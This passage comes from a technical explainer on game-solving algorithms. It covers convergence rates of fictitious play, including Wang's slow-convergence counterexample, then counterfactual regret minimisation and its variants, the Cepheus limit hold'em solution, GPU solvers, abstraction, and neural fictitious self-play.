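That left a weaker conjecture, for players who break ties by a fixed rule. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved it for games in which a payoff arises only when the two choices match, such as the number game. Much as in rock-paper-scissors, play alternates between two kinds of phase. Each pair of phases raises the total gap by at most a constant and lasts at least as many rounds as the size of the gap. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extended the result to weighted generalisations of rock-paper-scissors,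 for players who start identically, and the weaker conjecture seemed fairly safe.

### Wang's three blocks

In July 2025, Wang refuted Karlin's conjecture that the error of fictitious play falls as $t^{-1/2}$, using a game with ten actions per player in which the error falls only as $t^{-1/3}$. After both players open with a particular action, no ties occur, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence.

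Nine of the ten actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, joined by small payoffs between the copies:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} R & B & -B \\ -B & R & B \\ B & -B & R \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $R$ is the rock-paper-scissors matrix, and the entries of $B$ lie between about −0.02 and −0.08. While the players use actions in the first block, the scores in the second block rise slowly and those in the third fall. Eventually the scores in the second block overtake those in the first, play moves to the second block, and the scores in the third start to rise. The tenth action only sets the starting scores, through its payoffs against the other nine.

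This slows convergence because the top score climbs faster than in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the climb slows as the runs lengthen. Wang chose $B$ so that when a block's turn comes round again, the differences between its three scores match those of a game that has run for far fewer rounds. In phase $k$ a block resumes as though it had been running for about $36k^2$ rounds, and stops at about $144k^2$. Over these $108k^2$ rounds the top score climbs by about $4k$. At its next turn, three phases later, the block resumes as though it had run for about $36(k+3)^2$ rounds, so the top score climbs faster again. After $K$ phases the top score is of order $K^2$ and the number of rounds $t$ is of order $K^3$. The error is their ratio, which is of order $1/K$, or $t^{-1/3}$. In a single game of rock-paper-scissors, the top score is of order $K$ after order $K^2$ rounds, so the error is of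 order $t^{-1/2}$.

The timing has to be exact, because a block that took over a few rounds early would permanently break the pattern. Wang searched for suitable numbers by brute force. Each block leads by only 1/27 of a point when it takes over.

Further levels of nesting can slow fictitious play beyond the cube root. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct for every $k \ge 2$ a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions a side in which the error falls as $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after a prescribed first action. The rate is $t^{-1/4}$ with 20 actions a side and $t^{-1/8}$ with 76. They keep one copy of the smaller game instead of three and add two sorts of actions. One added action becomes the best response just when a stretch of play in the smaller game ends, and the others then restore the score differences from which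 the next stretch can start. They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean. No fixed negative power of $t$ can therefore bound the error of fictitious play in all zero-sum games, even without ties.

This may not matter much to anyone who wants to use fictitious play. In their twenty-action game, the first outer phase of the pattern takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds to complete, which they attribute to conservative choices in the construction. They also have a seven-action game with the cube-root rate. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations, which used random payoffs and random tie-breaking, were consistent with the square-root rate. It is an open question which features of a game ensure that rate, so in a particular game it is more sensible to measure the error than to predict it.

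Convergence should be measured by exploitability rather than by how much the policy moves, because a game may have many equilibria and Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the average policies approach the set of them. Suppose player 1 picks one of two rows and player 2 picks one of three columns, where player 1's payoffs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/4, 1/4). Any policy that plays each row at least a quarter of the time guarantees player 1 the game's value of 1/4, so all such policies are equilibrium policies. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) covers games like this, where a player's equilibrium policies fill a whole region and all of them use every action. It shows that if the player starts with no prior beliefs, their average policy never settles on a single equilibrium policy, however ties are broken.

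### Overshooting and its remedies

In the worked example, the top score rose only because a player stayed with an action for one round too many, which suggests where the slowness comes from. If rounds were infinitely short, players would switch at the moment of a tie and the top score would stay constant. Dividing it by the elapsed time would then give an error proportional to $1/t$. Christopher Harris proved this rate for continuous-time fictitious play in 1998. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) describes the sum of the two players' top scores as an energy that continuous play conserves and each discrete step either preserves or increases.

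No algorithm that averages one action per round can converge faster than $1/t$ in general, because each round moves the average by only about $1/t$. Several modifications of fictitious play are meant to reach that rate in discrete time.

*Optimistic* fictitious play counts the opponent's latest action twice when it computes the best response, as a guess that the opponent will repeat it. In rock-paper-scissors, with the same tie-breaking as before, the sequence becomes rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock. After six rounds the average is exactly uniform. From then on the players cycle through paper, scissors and rock, the top score never exceeds 1, and the average is exactly uniform again every third round. For games where each player has two actions and the only equilibrium mixes both, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the energy stays bounded, which implies the $1/t$ rate. Their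 experiments on larger games, with up to 15 actions in the main illustration, point the same way, but they have no proof for these games. Robinson had found that taking turns was faster in her examples, but Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that in matching pennies the energy of alternating play still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt t$ from nearly all starting points.

In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022), each player computes the opponent's next best response, adds it to the opponent's average strategy, and plays a best response to the result. This takes two best responses per player per round. Regardless of how ties between best responses are broken, the method provably converges at a rate of $1/t$ in rock-paper-scissors, its four-action analogue, and a ladder-like game where each action beats only the one below it. In all other zero-sum games, its worst-case bound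 is at least as good as that of fictitious play.

Another remedy is to change the step size. In each round, fictitious play moves the average policy a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards the best response. This is a form of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way of optimising over a region with corners, which finds the corner that looks best from the current point and takes a step towards it. The step need not be $1/(t+1)$. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) instead chooses the step that minimises NashConv in each round. Without modification, this rule can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors. If both players begin with rock, the best step is 2/3 of the way to paper. At the resulting policy (1/3, 2/3, 0), paper and scissors are equally good replies. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, the best step has length zero, and in their runs only rounding errors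 got the algorithm moving again. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore impose a small minimum step, call the result almost greedy fictitious play, and prove a $1/t$ rate with a constant that depends on the game and can be poor. In random games, this version beat the original fictitious play.

### Averaging in a sequential game

Treating every deterministic policy as a single action turns poker into a matrix game, but the matrix would be impossibly large. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) shows how to run fictitious play on the game tree itself. The tree walk from the previous section computes the best response, so the difficult step is averaging the policies.

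Take player 1 in Kuhn poker, holding the queen. Suppose the average policy so far checks one time in ten and always folds if a bet follows, whereas the new best response always checks and then calls. Give the two equal weight. It is tempting to average the two policies at each information set and conclude that player 1 calls half the time. But a player who tossed a coin before each hand to choose between the policies would arrive at this decision ten times as often with the second one, so an opponent who bets would see a call 10 times out of 11. The average therefore has to weight each policy by how often its own actions lead to the decision:

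$$\pi_{t+1}(u) = \pi_t(u) + \frac{\alpha\, x_\beta(u)\,\big(\beta(u) - \pi_t(u)\big)}{(1-\alpha)\, x_\pi(u) + \alpha\, x_\beta(u)}$$

Here $u$ is the information set, $\beta$ is the new best response, and $\alpha$ is the weight it receives (1/2 in the example). The terms $x_\pi(u)$ and $x_\beta(u)$ are the products of the player's own action probabilities on the way to $u$ under $\pi$ and $\beta$. With $x_\pi = 0.1$ and $x_\beta = 1$, the formula gives 10/11.

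With this weighting, the process on the tree is equivalent to fictitious play on the huge matrix and converges under the same conditions, while the work per round grows only in proportion to the number of game states. Heinrich and colleagues rely on a generalisation of fictitious play that allows imperfect best responses as long as their shortfall tends to zero, and weights other than $1/(t+1)$ as long as they tend to zero but add up to infinity. This flexibility allows the best responses to be learned, and later work does so with neural networks.

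### Shapley's game

Robinson's theorem requires the players to have opposed interests. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. In its usual form, each player names a number from 1 to 3. The row player scores a point when both name the same number, and the column player scores a point by naming the number after the row player's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise neither scores. The only equilibrium is for both to choose among the three numbers with equal probability, which earns each of them a third of a point per round on average.

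If both players start on 1, the column player sees a history of 1s and moves to 2. After a while the row player also moves to 2, the column player then moves to 3, and play continues through six combinations and back to the first. The game resembles rock-paper-scissors except for the length of the stretches. In rock-paper-scissors they last 1, 3, 5, then 7 rounds, so the latest one makes up a shrinking share of the history and the average settles. In Shapley's game each stretch eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest always accounts for nearly a third of all rounds so far and the average never settles. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes the equilibrium as unstable, with averages that start near it spiralling outwards to a six-sided loop called the Shapley polygon. The players still do rather well, since the cycle avoids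 the three combinations that give a payoff of zero.

Moon lists other classes of games in which fictitious play converges: games in which the players' interests are identical, potential games (in which a single common function tracks every player's gain from changing actions), and two-player games with nondegenerate payoffs in which one player has only two actions. Outside these classes, it can still be a useful heuristic. *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026) applies it to first-price auctions without claiming that it must converge in all of them.

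### What it offers as a reference

For a zero-sum matrix game of moderate size, linear programming finds the equilibrium in polynomial time, so there is little reason to use fictitious play. Fictitious play has the advantage when the matrix can't be written down, because apart from the averaging it needs only a best-response oracle, a routine that returns a best response to a fixed opponent. The tree walk is such a routine, and a learning algorithm is approximately one. With an exact oracle, each round already computes the two best responses that NashConv requires, so someone who stops after any round has both a policy and its exact exploitability.

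Fictitious play is slow because it needs so many best responses. The best-response computation for limit hold'em took 72 processors a little over a day, so repeating it for 900 rounds would take them about two and a half years. Solvers that minimise regret do not need a full best response in each round, and in practice they have mostly replaced fictitious play for producing reference strategies with near-zero exploitability.

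## How does counterfactual regret minimisation work, and why is it the usual reference solver?

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, keeps almost the same running totals as fictitious play. Fictitious play puts a player's whole next move on the action with the highest total, however small its lead, while CFR divides the move among all the actions that would have done better than the player did. CFR makes this choice separately at each information set, which avoids searching the enormous list of complete policies. Most of the near-equilibrium policies that researchers use as references come from CFR or one of its variants.

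### Regret matching

A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have won by always playing it, given what the opponent did. In the terms of the previous section, it is the action's score minus the player's total winnings so far. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell proposed regret matching, in which players choose each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player picks uniformly at random.

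*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the method with rock-paper-scissors. A player who plays scissors against rock loses a point. Rock would have tied and paper would have won, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 2 and 0, and the next policy is (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the player then draws rock and meets paper, that round's regrets are 0, 1 and 2, the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next policy is (1/6, 1/2, 1/3).

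A solver doesn't need to draw an action, because it can average over the player's policy. Let $v_t(a)$ be what action $a$ earns in round $t$, and $\sigma_t$ the player's policy. The round adds $r_t(a) = v_t(a) - \sum_b \sigma_t(b)\,v_t(b)$ to the regret for $a$. Since $\sigma_t$ is proportional to the positive parts $R^+_{t-1}$ of the earlier totals,

$$\sum_a R^+_{t-1}(a)\, r_t(a) = 0$$

Each round's vector of new regrets is orthogonal to the vector of old positive regrets, so the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most $|A|L^2$ per round, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ the range of their values. After $T$ rounds, no action's total regret can exceed $L\sqrt{|A|T}$, whatever the opponent has done. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) traces this bound to David Blackwell's work of the 1950s. The average regret per round therefore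 falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/2}$ in every game, whereas no fixed power of $T$ bounds the error of fictitious play.

### From regret to exploitability

Regret compares a player with the player's own alternatives, while NashConv measures a pair of policies against best responses. In a two-player zero-sum game the two are the same thing. Let $\pi^t$ be the pair of policies in round $t$, and let each player's alternatives be complete policies for the whole game. Player 1's average regret is

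$$\bar R_1 = \max_{\pi_1'} \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2^t) \;-\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(\pi^t)$$

and player 2's has the same form. When the two are added, the last terms cancel, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. In the first term, playing $\pi_1'$ against each of player 2's past policies in turn earns the same on average as playing it against their average $\bar\pi_2$. This leaves

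$$\bar R_1 + \bar R_2 = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\bar\pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\bar\pi_1,\pi_2') = \text{NashConv}(\bar\pi)$$

The exploitability of the average policy is thus the mean of the two players' average regrets. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007), which introduced CFR, gives this result as a bound. If both average regrets are below $\varepsilon$, the average policies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching policy.

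The identity applies only to the reach-weighted average policy from the previous section. Neller and Lanctot describe the policies of individual rounds as highly erratic, since an action that belongs in the equilibrium may have negative total regret for a while and get zero probability.

### Counterfactual value

Regret matching over complete policies would need a total for each of them, and their number grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues replaced it with a regret that belongs to a single information set. For player $i$, the counterfactual value of action $a$ at information set $I$ is

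$$v_i(I,a) = \sum_{h\in I} p_{-i}(h) \sum_{z} p(ha,z)\,u_i(z)$$

Here $p_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent take the actions that lead to history $h$, and $p(ha,z)$ is the probability of going from there to the ending $z$ if $i$ plays $a$ and everyone then follows the current policies. The player's own earlier actions are given probability 1, as if the player had been trying to reach $I$, hence the word "counterfactual". CFR computes these totals in the same way as the best-response walk, except that on the way back up it averages them at each of the player's decisions using the player's current policy, while the best response keeps the largest.

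If both players in Kuhn poker start from uniform policies and player 1 is dealt the queen, an opening bet wins 1.5 chips on average against the jack, because player 2 folds half the time and otherwise loses two chips. Against the king, the bet loses 0.5 chips on average. Each deal has probability 1/6, so betting has a counterfactual value of (1.5 − 0.5)/6 = 1/6. Checking wins 0.75 chips on average against the jack and loses 1.25 against the king, so its counterfactual value is −1/12. The uniform policy's value is the average of the two, 1/24. Subtracting this from each action's value gives regrets of 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking, so player 1 always bets the queen in the second iteration.

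After the same update, player 2 bets after every check and, when facing a bet, folds only the jack. Betting the queen now wins one chip from the jack and loses two to the king, a value of −1/6, while checking and then calling breaks even. The second iteration therefore adds 0 to the regret for betting and 1/6 to the regret for checking, bringing the totals to 1/8 and 1/24. In the third iteration, player 1 therefore bets the queen three times in four, whereas in equilibrium player 1 never bets the queen.

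In the second iteration player 1 never checks the queen, and so never faces a bet with it. The regrets at that later decision still change, because the calculation treats player 1's own actions leading there as having probability 1. Player 1 needs a sensible policy there to judge whether to check. The average policy weights each iteration by the actual probability of those actions, so the second iteration adds nothing to it at that decision.

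### One small problem per information set

It is not obvious that choosing well at each information set separately makes the whole policy good, since the value of an early choice depends on later ones. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that it does. Compare a player's record with any deterministic policy $\pi_i^*$ that the player might have used throughout. The gain from switching splits into local regrets:

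$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big[u_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^t) - u_i(\pi^t)\big] \;=\; \sum_{I} R_i\big(I,\pi_i^*(I)\big)$$

The sum on the right runs over the information sets that $\pi_i^*$ does not rule out by its own earlier actions, and $R_i(I,a)$ is the total counterfactual regret for action $a$ at $I$. No term can exceed the largest positive regret at its information set, so if every information set keeps its own regrets small, the overall regret is small too. Running regret matching at each of them gives

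$$\bar R_i \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the range of player $i$'s payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ the number of the player's information sets, and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, the right-hand side is about $34/\sqrt T$. After 10,000 iterations that guarantees an average regret below 0.34 chips, which is hardly worth having in a game with one-chip bets. The bound proves that the method converges, but is far too loose to say when to stop. For that, people compute the exploitability.

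Li and Huang lay out an iteration in four steps:

1. Go down the tree and compute the reach probabilities under the current policies.
2. Come back up and compute the counterfactual values.
3. Add each action's regret to its running total.
4. Apply regret matching to get the next policy, and add the current one to the average.

CFR stores two numbers for each action at each information set, one for the regret and one for the average policy. Linear programming can also solve these games, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of information sets, while CFR's grows linearly (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*). Memory usually limits the size of the games that people can solve. In 2005 linear programming solved a small research version of hold'em with 3.94 million information sets, and by 2012 CFR had solved simplified versions of limit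 hold'em with 38 billion.

### Sampling

The first large application of CFR avoided traversing the whole game tree in each iteration. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced limit hold'em to a game with 1.65 × 10¹² states and, in each iteration, dealt one set of cards and updated only the information sets that were possible with those cards. An iteration visited 18,496 states, and a single processor core completed about 750 iterations per second. After 200 million iterations, when the average state had been visited fewer than 2.5 times, the policy was exploitable by less than 13 mbb/g within the reduced game. After two billion iterations, which took four processors just under 14 days, it was exploitable by 2.2 mbb/g.

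Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR) is the family of such methods. *External sampling* tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating, but samples one action for the opponent and one outcome for chance. *Outcome sampling* follows one line of play to its end and reweights the result to correct for the lines it skipped. In both, the sampled regrets equal the true ones on average, so the method still converges. The updates are noisier, but each iteration takes much less computation. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020) describes poker programs whose game tree was too large for even a moderate number of full traversals.

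Random deals come up unevenly, which slows MCCFR. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, changed only how the program samples chance events. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 among an event's possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Each visit moves a pointer along the interval by about 0.618 (the golden ratio minus one), wrapping around at the end, and picks the outcome where it lands. After $N$ visits, the outcome frequencies differ from their probabilities by order $\log N/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for random sampling. Final exploitability fell by 28% in Kuhn poker and 25% in Leduc poker. In liar's dice and four no-limit hold'em endgames, the difference was too small to detect.

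### Changing how regrets add up

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+, published in 2014, resets every negative regret total to zero after each iteration. In the Kuhn example, checking the queen had a regret of −1/8 after the first iteration. Plain CFR adds the second iteration's gain of 1/6 to that total, which leaves checking with 1/24. With the reset, checking has the full 1/6 against 1/8 for betting, so player 1 bets the queen three times in seven instead of three times in four. An action that has looked bad for a thousand iterations can therefore return as soon as it becomes useful.

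Tammelin and colleagues proved that this version of regret matching has the same worst-case bound, $L\sqrt{|A|T}$. They also proved that its regret is at most $kL\sqrt{|A|T}$ against the best sequence of actions that switches at most $k-1$ times, whereas the regret of ordinary regret matching can grow in proportion to $T$ after a single switch. CFR+ weights the policy of iteration $t$ by $t$ when it averages, so the poor early policies soon have little effect on the average. This weighting speeds up CFR+ but slows down plain CFR. CFR+ also drops sampling and updates the players in turn.

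Later variants change how the regret totals are updated or used. Discounted CFR, by Brown and Sandholm (2019), multiplies positive totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$ after each iteration and negative ones by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$. Kim and Sandholm report the usual setting as $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, with policies weighted by $t^2$. This setting halves negative totals at each iteration instead of resetting them to zero as CFR+ does, and CFR+ is the extreme case with $\alpha=\infty$ and $\beta=-\infty$. Predictive CFR+ estimates the next iteration's regrets, usually by assuming they will equal the latest ones, and adds the estimate to the totals before choosing a policy. It is the counterpart of optimistic fictitious play. Kim and Sandholm rate it as the strongest variant in most applications, though not in poker, where others have found it slower than CFR+.

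### Taking turns

The last ingredient of CFR+ is alternating updates. Plain CFR updates both players simultaneously, from the same pair of policies. With alternating updates, player 1 goes first and player 2 responds to player 1's new policy. Li and Huang compared the two orders in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (October 2026), with the other ingredients of CFR+ in place. The table shows how many times higher exploitability was with simultaneous updates than with alternating updates after 10,000 iterations.

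| Game | Simultaneous ÷ alternating |
|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 119 |
| Leduc poker | 321 |
| Liar's dice, 8,177 nodes | 8 |
| Liar's dice, 51,176 nodes | 5.1 |
| Liar's dice, 294,877 nodes | 3.1 |

In liar's dice the advantage of alternating updates shrinks as the game grows, so the figure for Leduc poker is a poor guide to other games. The gain in running time can also be smaller than the table suggests, because some solvers need only one pass for a simultaneous update but two for an alternating one.

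Alternation is faster partly because player 2's fresh information goes into the regret totals and stays there. Many people explain the speed-up as a kind of optimism, since player 2 in effect sees the opponent's next move. Li and Huang tested this explanation by giving player 2 the same information as a prediction that affects one choice and is then discarded. Over 47 matrix games, the resulting error was a median of 33 times larger than with alternation. Storing even half of the information permanently brought the median error to within a factor of two. The information also has to be fresh, as the median error was 2.6 times larger when 1% of what player 2 used was out of date.

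Part of the gain from alternating updates comes from how regret translates into NashConv. Player 2's average policy can be paired with the average of the policies that player 1 produced in response. The NashConv of this pair is the sum of the players' regrets minus the amount by which each of player 1's updates improved on the old policy against the same opponent. Under CFR+ this amount is never negative. Li and Huang attribute about 60% of the speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, to smaller regrets and most of the rest to this subtracted term. It is still unclear why the regrets are smaller, or whether alternation guarantees a faster rate. The reverse holds in fictitious play, where optimism bounds the error in small games and alternation does not.

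### Cepheus

In January 2015 a group at the University of Alberta, working with Tammelin, announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. They produced their program, Cepheus, with a single long run of CFR+. Earlier groups had solved smaller versions, but this run covered the full game, which has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ once equivalent suits are merged. That was about a thousand times more than in any imperfect-information game solved before.

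At four bytes per number, the regrets and the average policy would have taken up 262 TiB. The group needed 10.9 TiB because they did not store the average policy, which halved the total, and they compressed the regrets by a factor of about 13. They rounded the regrets to integers and sorted the cards so that similar hands were next to each other, which let the program predict each value from its neighbours and store only the error. Compression suits CFR+ because every iteration goes through all the values in order. A sampling method updates scattered values, so it would have to unpack a whole block to change a few numbers.

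Even so, the data didn't fit in memory, so they were stored on the local disks of 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. One machine handled the first two betting rounds, and the others divided up the 110,565 subgames that follow, one for each combination of betting sequence and public cards. In each iteration the first machine sent out reach probabilities and received counterfactual values, about 2 GiB of traffic in all. An iteration took 61 minutes, and the run lasted 1,579 iterations, or 68.5 days on 4,800 cores. Each iteration therefore took about 200 processor-days, more than the 76 that Johanson and colleagues needed for an exact best response in the same game. A full iteration of CFR+ thus takes at least as much computation as a round of fictitious play, and the method succeeds because it needs so few iterations.

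The final policy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues chose their target by asking when a person could tell the policy from a perfect one. An opponent who played the best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the total has a standard deviation of about 39,000. To be ahead with 95% confidence, the opponent needs expected winnings of at least 1.64 times that, which takes an edge of just over 1 mbb per hand. Against Cepheus the expected winnings are about 60,000 big blinds, a little short of the threshold. Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play cannot distinguish the solution from an exact one with 95% confidence. This definition depends on the game's variance, and the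 same exploitability would show up much sooner in a game with less of it.

The run also showed that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g under perfect play, based on exploitability measured separately for each seat.

Cepheus plays the last policy of the run. The group also computed an average policy but discarded it because it was more exploitable. No theorem guaranteed that the last policy would be any good, but the group could rely on it because Johanson and colleagues had made exact exploitability computable in this game four years earlier.

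### Faster solvers since

No-limit hold'em has 10¹⁶⁴ states, too many to store in a table. DeepStack and Libratus, the first programs to beat professionals at the two-player game, therefore solved the rest of the game during play. The quality of their play depends on how many iterations of CFR fit into a few seconds. Libratus used a supercomputer, whereas Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, use one desktop machine with five processor threads and a graphics processor. On a tree of more than a billion histories, cut off at a fixed depth, one iteration takes about 50 milliseconds, 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than with a single thread. A neural network estimates the values beyond the cut-off, so the solution also depends on that network.

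For games whose whole tree fits in memory, graphics processors have recently become worthwhile. Kim and Sandholm's solver turns each level of the tree into a matrix multiplication. On a version of the board game Battleship with 52 million nodes, it ran about 4,100 times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ code. On Leduc poker it ran at about half the speed of that code, and on Kuhn poker it was 360 times slower, because starting a job on the graphics processor takes longer than the arithmetic. OpenSpiel's code is also a weak baseline for speed, since its designers aimed for readability.

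Li and Huang's *GPU-CFR* describes a solver that turns a game into flat arrays. Only the numbers change between iterations, so the program records the sequence of operations once and replays it with a single command. It ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's solver on the same graphics processor. On the four largest of its eight test games, it ran 14 to 258 times faster than LiteEFG, one of the fastest open-source solvers for ordinary processors. An endgame of no-limit hold'em with 83,040 information sets takes 0.4 milliseconds per iteration, or four seconds for ten thousand iterations. A researcher testing a learning algorithm on a game of this size can therefore compute a new reference solution for each variation of the rules.

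### Playing against the reference

A solver gives researchers a policy with known exploitability that can also serve as an opponent. If an agent's average winnings against this reference over both seats appear to exceed the reference's exploitability, the excess is due to luck or a bug. The amount the agent loses to the reference is a lower bound on the agent's own exploitability.

The bound can be very loose. Bowling and colleagues played Cepheus against the University of Alberta's earlier programs for a million deals per match, playing each deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

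| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27.4 ± 2.9 | 298 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 ± 2.6 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 ± 2.5 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 ± 2.4 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 37 |

Johanson, Bard and colleagues trained CFR-BR against full-game best responses, and their paper gives its exploitability as 41 mbb/g. CFR-BR lost about as much to Cepheus as Hyperborean 2011 did, although a perfect opponent would win almost three times as much from Hyperborean 2011. Cepheus won about 4% of what a perfect opponent would have won from Hyperborean 2009. Without the duplicated deals, a match of 100,000 games would have had a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, which is larger than any loss in the table.

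Scoring an agent by how closely its choices match the reference's is also unwise, because a game can have many equilibria. An agent that plays a hand differently from Cepheus may be wrong or may be following another equilibrium, and only measuring its exploitability can show which.

### Rules, memory and shrunken games

CFR needs a model of the game's rules. To compute counterfactual values, the program needs the probability of every chance event and has to try actions that the players didn't take, from situations they didn't reach. External sampling reduces the computation but still has to return to a position and try each action. Someone who can only watch or play games is limited to outcome sampling, which gives noisy estimates, or methods such as ESCHER, which learn the values with neural networks.

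The size of the regret table is the other constraint. When the table is too big, people solve a smaller, abstracted version of the game. Most kinds of abstraction are lossy, unlike merging equivalent suits. Information abstraction groups similar situations. Zinkevich and colleagues, for example, sorted the hands in each betting round into ten groups by a measure of their chances of winning, with a bonus for hands whose prospects were more variable. Action abstraction allows only a few of the legal moves, such as three or four bet sizes in no-limit poker. Imperfect-recall abstraction lets a player forget earlier information, which saves a lot of memory but violates the perfect-recall assumption behind the convergence proof.

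The solver then finds an equilibrium of the wrong game. If someone leaves paper out of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium of what remains is always to play rock. No opponent in the smaller game can beat this policy, but it has the worst possible exploitability in the real game.

A more detailed abstraction can give a worse policy. For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth action, "dodge", that loses 0.2 to each of the other three and ties with itself. An abstraction that contains only dodge produces a policy with an exploitability of 0.2. If the abstraction also includes rock, the solver chooses rock every time because rock beats dodge. Exploitability then rises to 1, because the abstraction still leaves out paper, which beats rock.

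Finer abstractions have usually helped in poker, as Johanson and colleagues found when they compared abstractions of increasing size. Hyperborean 2009 is an exception in the table above. Its makers wanted a much finer abstraction than they could solve whole, so they solved it in pieces and joined the results, a technique with no guarantee for the combined strategy. The program did better against Cepheus than its 2007 and 2008 predecessors, but its exploitability was 441 mbb/g, up from 267 a year earlier. No one knew this until 2011, because people could previously measure exploitability only inside the abstract game. Measured that way, the solution that Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007 was exploitable by 2.2 mbb/g, while Hyperborean 2007, which the same university built with a variant of CFR, was exploitable by 298 mbb/g in the real game.

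## What happens when a learned policy stands in for the exact best response?

Fictitious play needs only a best-response oracle, and reinforcement learning can supply one when the game is too large to traverse. When the opponent is fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can act as the oracle, as Lanctot and colleagues point out.

This still works when the opponent draws one of several policies at random before each game. Under perfect recall, such a mixture is equivalent to a single policy that randomises at each information set. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, attribute this equivalence to a theorem of Harold Kuhn. The reach-weighted average in fictitious play is one such policy.

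A serious drawback of learning is that its output doesn't show how much more the true best response would have earned than the learned policy. The tree walk doesn't have this problem because it computes the most that any policy can earn.

### Neural fictitious self-play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) uses neural networks for both parts of fictitious play. One network learns a best response by Q-learning, estimating the value of each action from a memory of recent moves and rewards. The other serves as the average policy and learns from a second memory to imitate the agent's own past best responses.

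The second memory weights past responses by reach without an explicit formula. If an agent plays each past response for the same number of whole hands, the responses that reach a decision more often contribute more of the moves recorded at that decision. A network trained to predict the recorded moves therefore learns the correctly weighted average.

The second memory has limited space, so it keeps a random sample of all past best-response moves, which preserves the share of old responses in the average. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves, training diverged.

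The agents also need a rule for which policy to play during training. If they all played their average policies, each could learn a response to the others but would never record itself playing that response. The agents therefore play their best response in 10% of games and their average policy in the rest. Each agent then learns to respond to the opponent's average policy, shifted slightly in the direction that policy is changing, much as in optimistic fictitious play. Progress stalled when the agents played their best response in 50% of games.

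In Leduc poker, Heinrich and Silver's method reached an exploitability of 0.06, compared with 2.37 for the random player. Exact fictitious play on the game tree takes about 1,000 iterations to reach that level. Q-learning agents that played against each other remained highly exploitable, and their average behaviour did not approach an equilibrium either. In limit hold'em, the method learned from the raw cards and bets and lost to the three best programs of the 2014 competition by 14 to 52 mbb/g. Heinrich and Silver did not measure exploitability in that game, so these losses give only a lower bound on it.

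Fictitious play converges more slowly with neural networks. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in matching pennies, a game with two actions per player, ordinary fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while the neural version needed more than 3,000. In rock-paper-scissors, the neural version needed more than 10,000.

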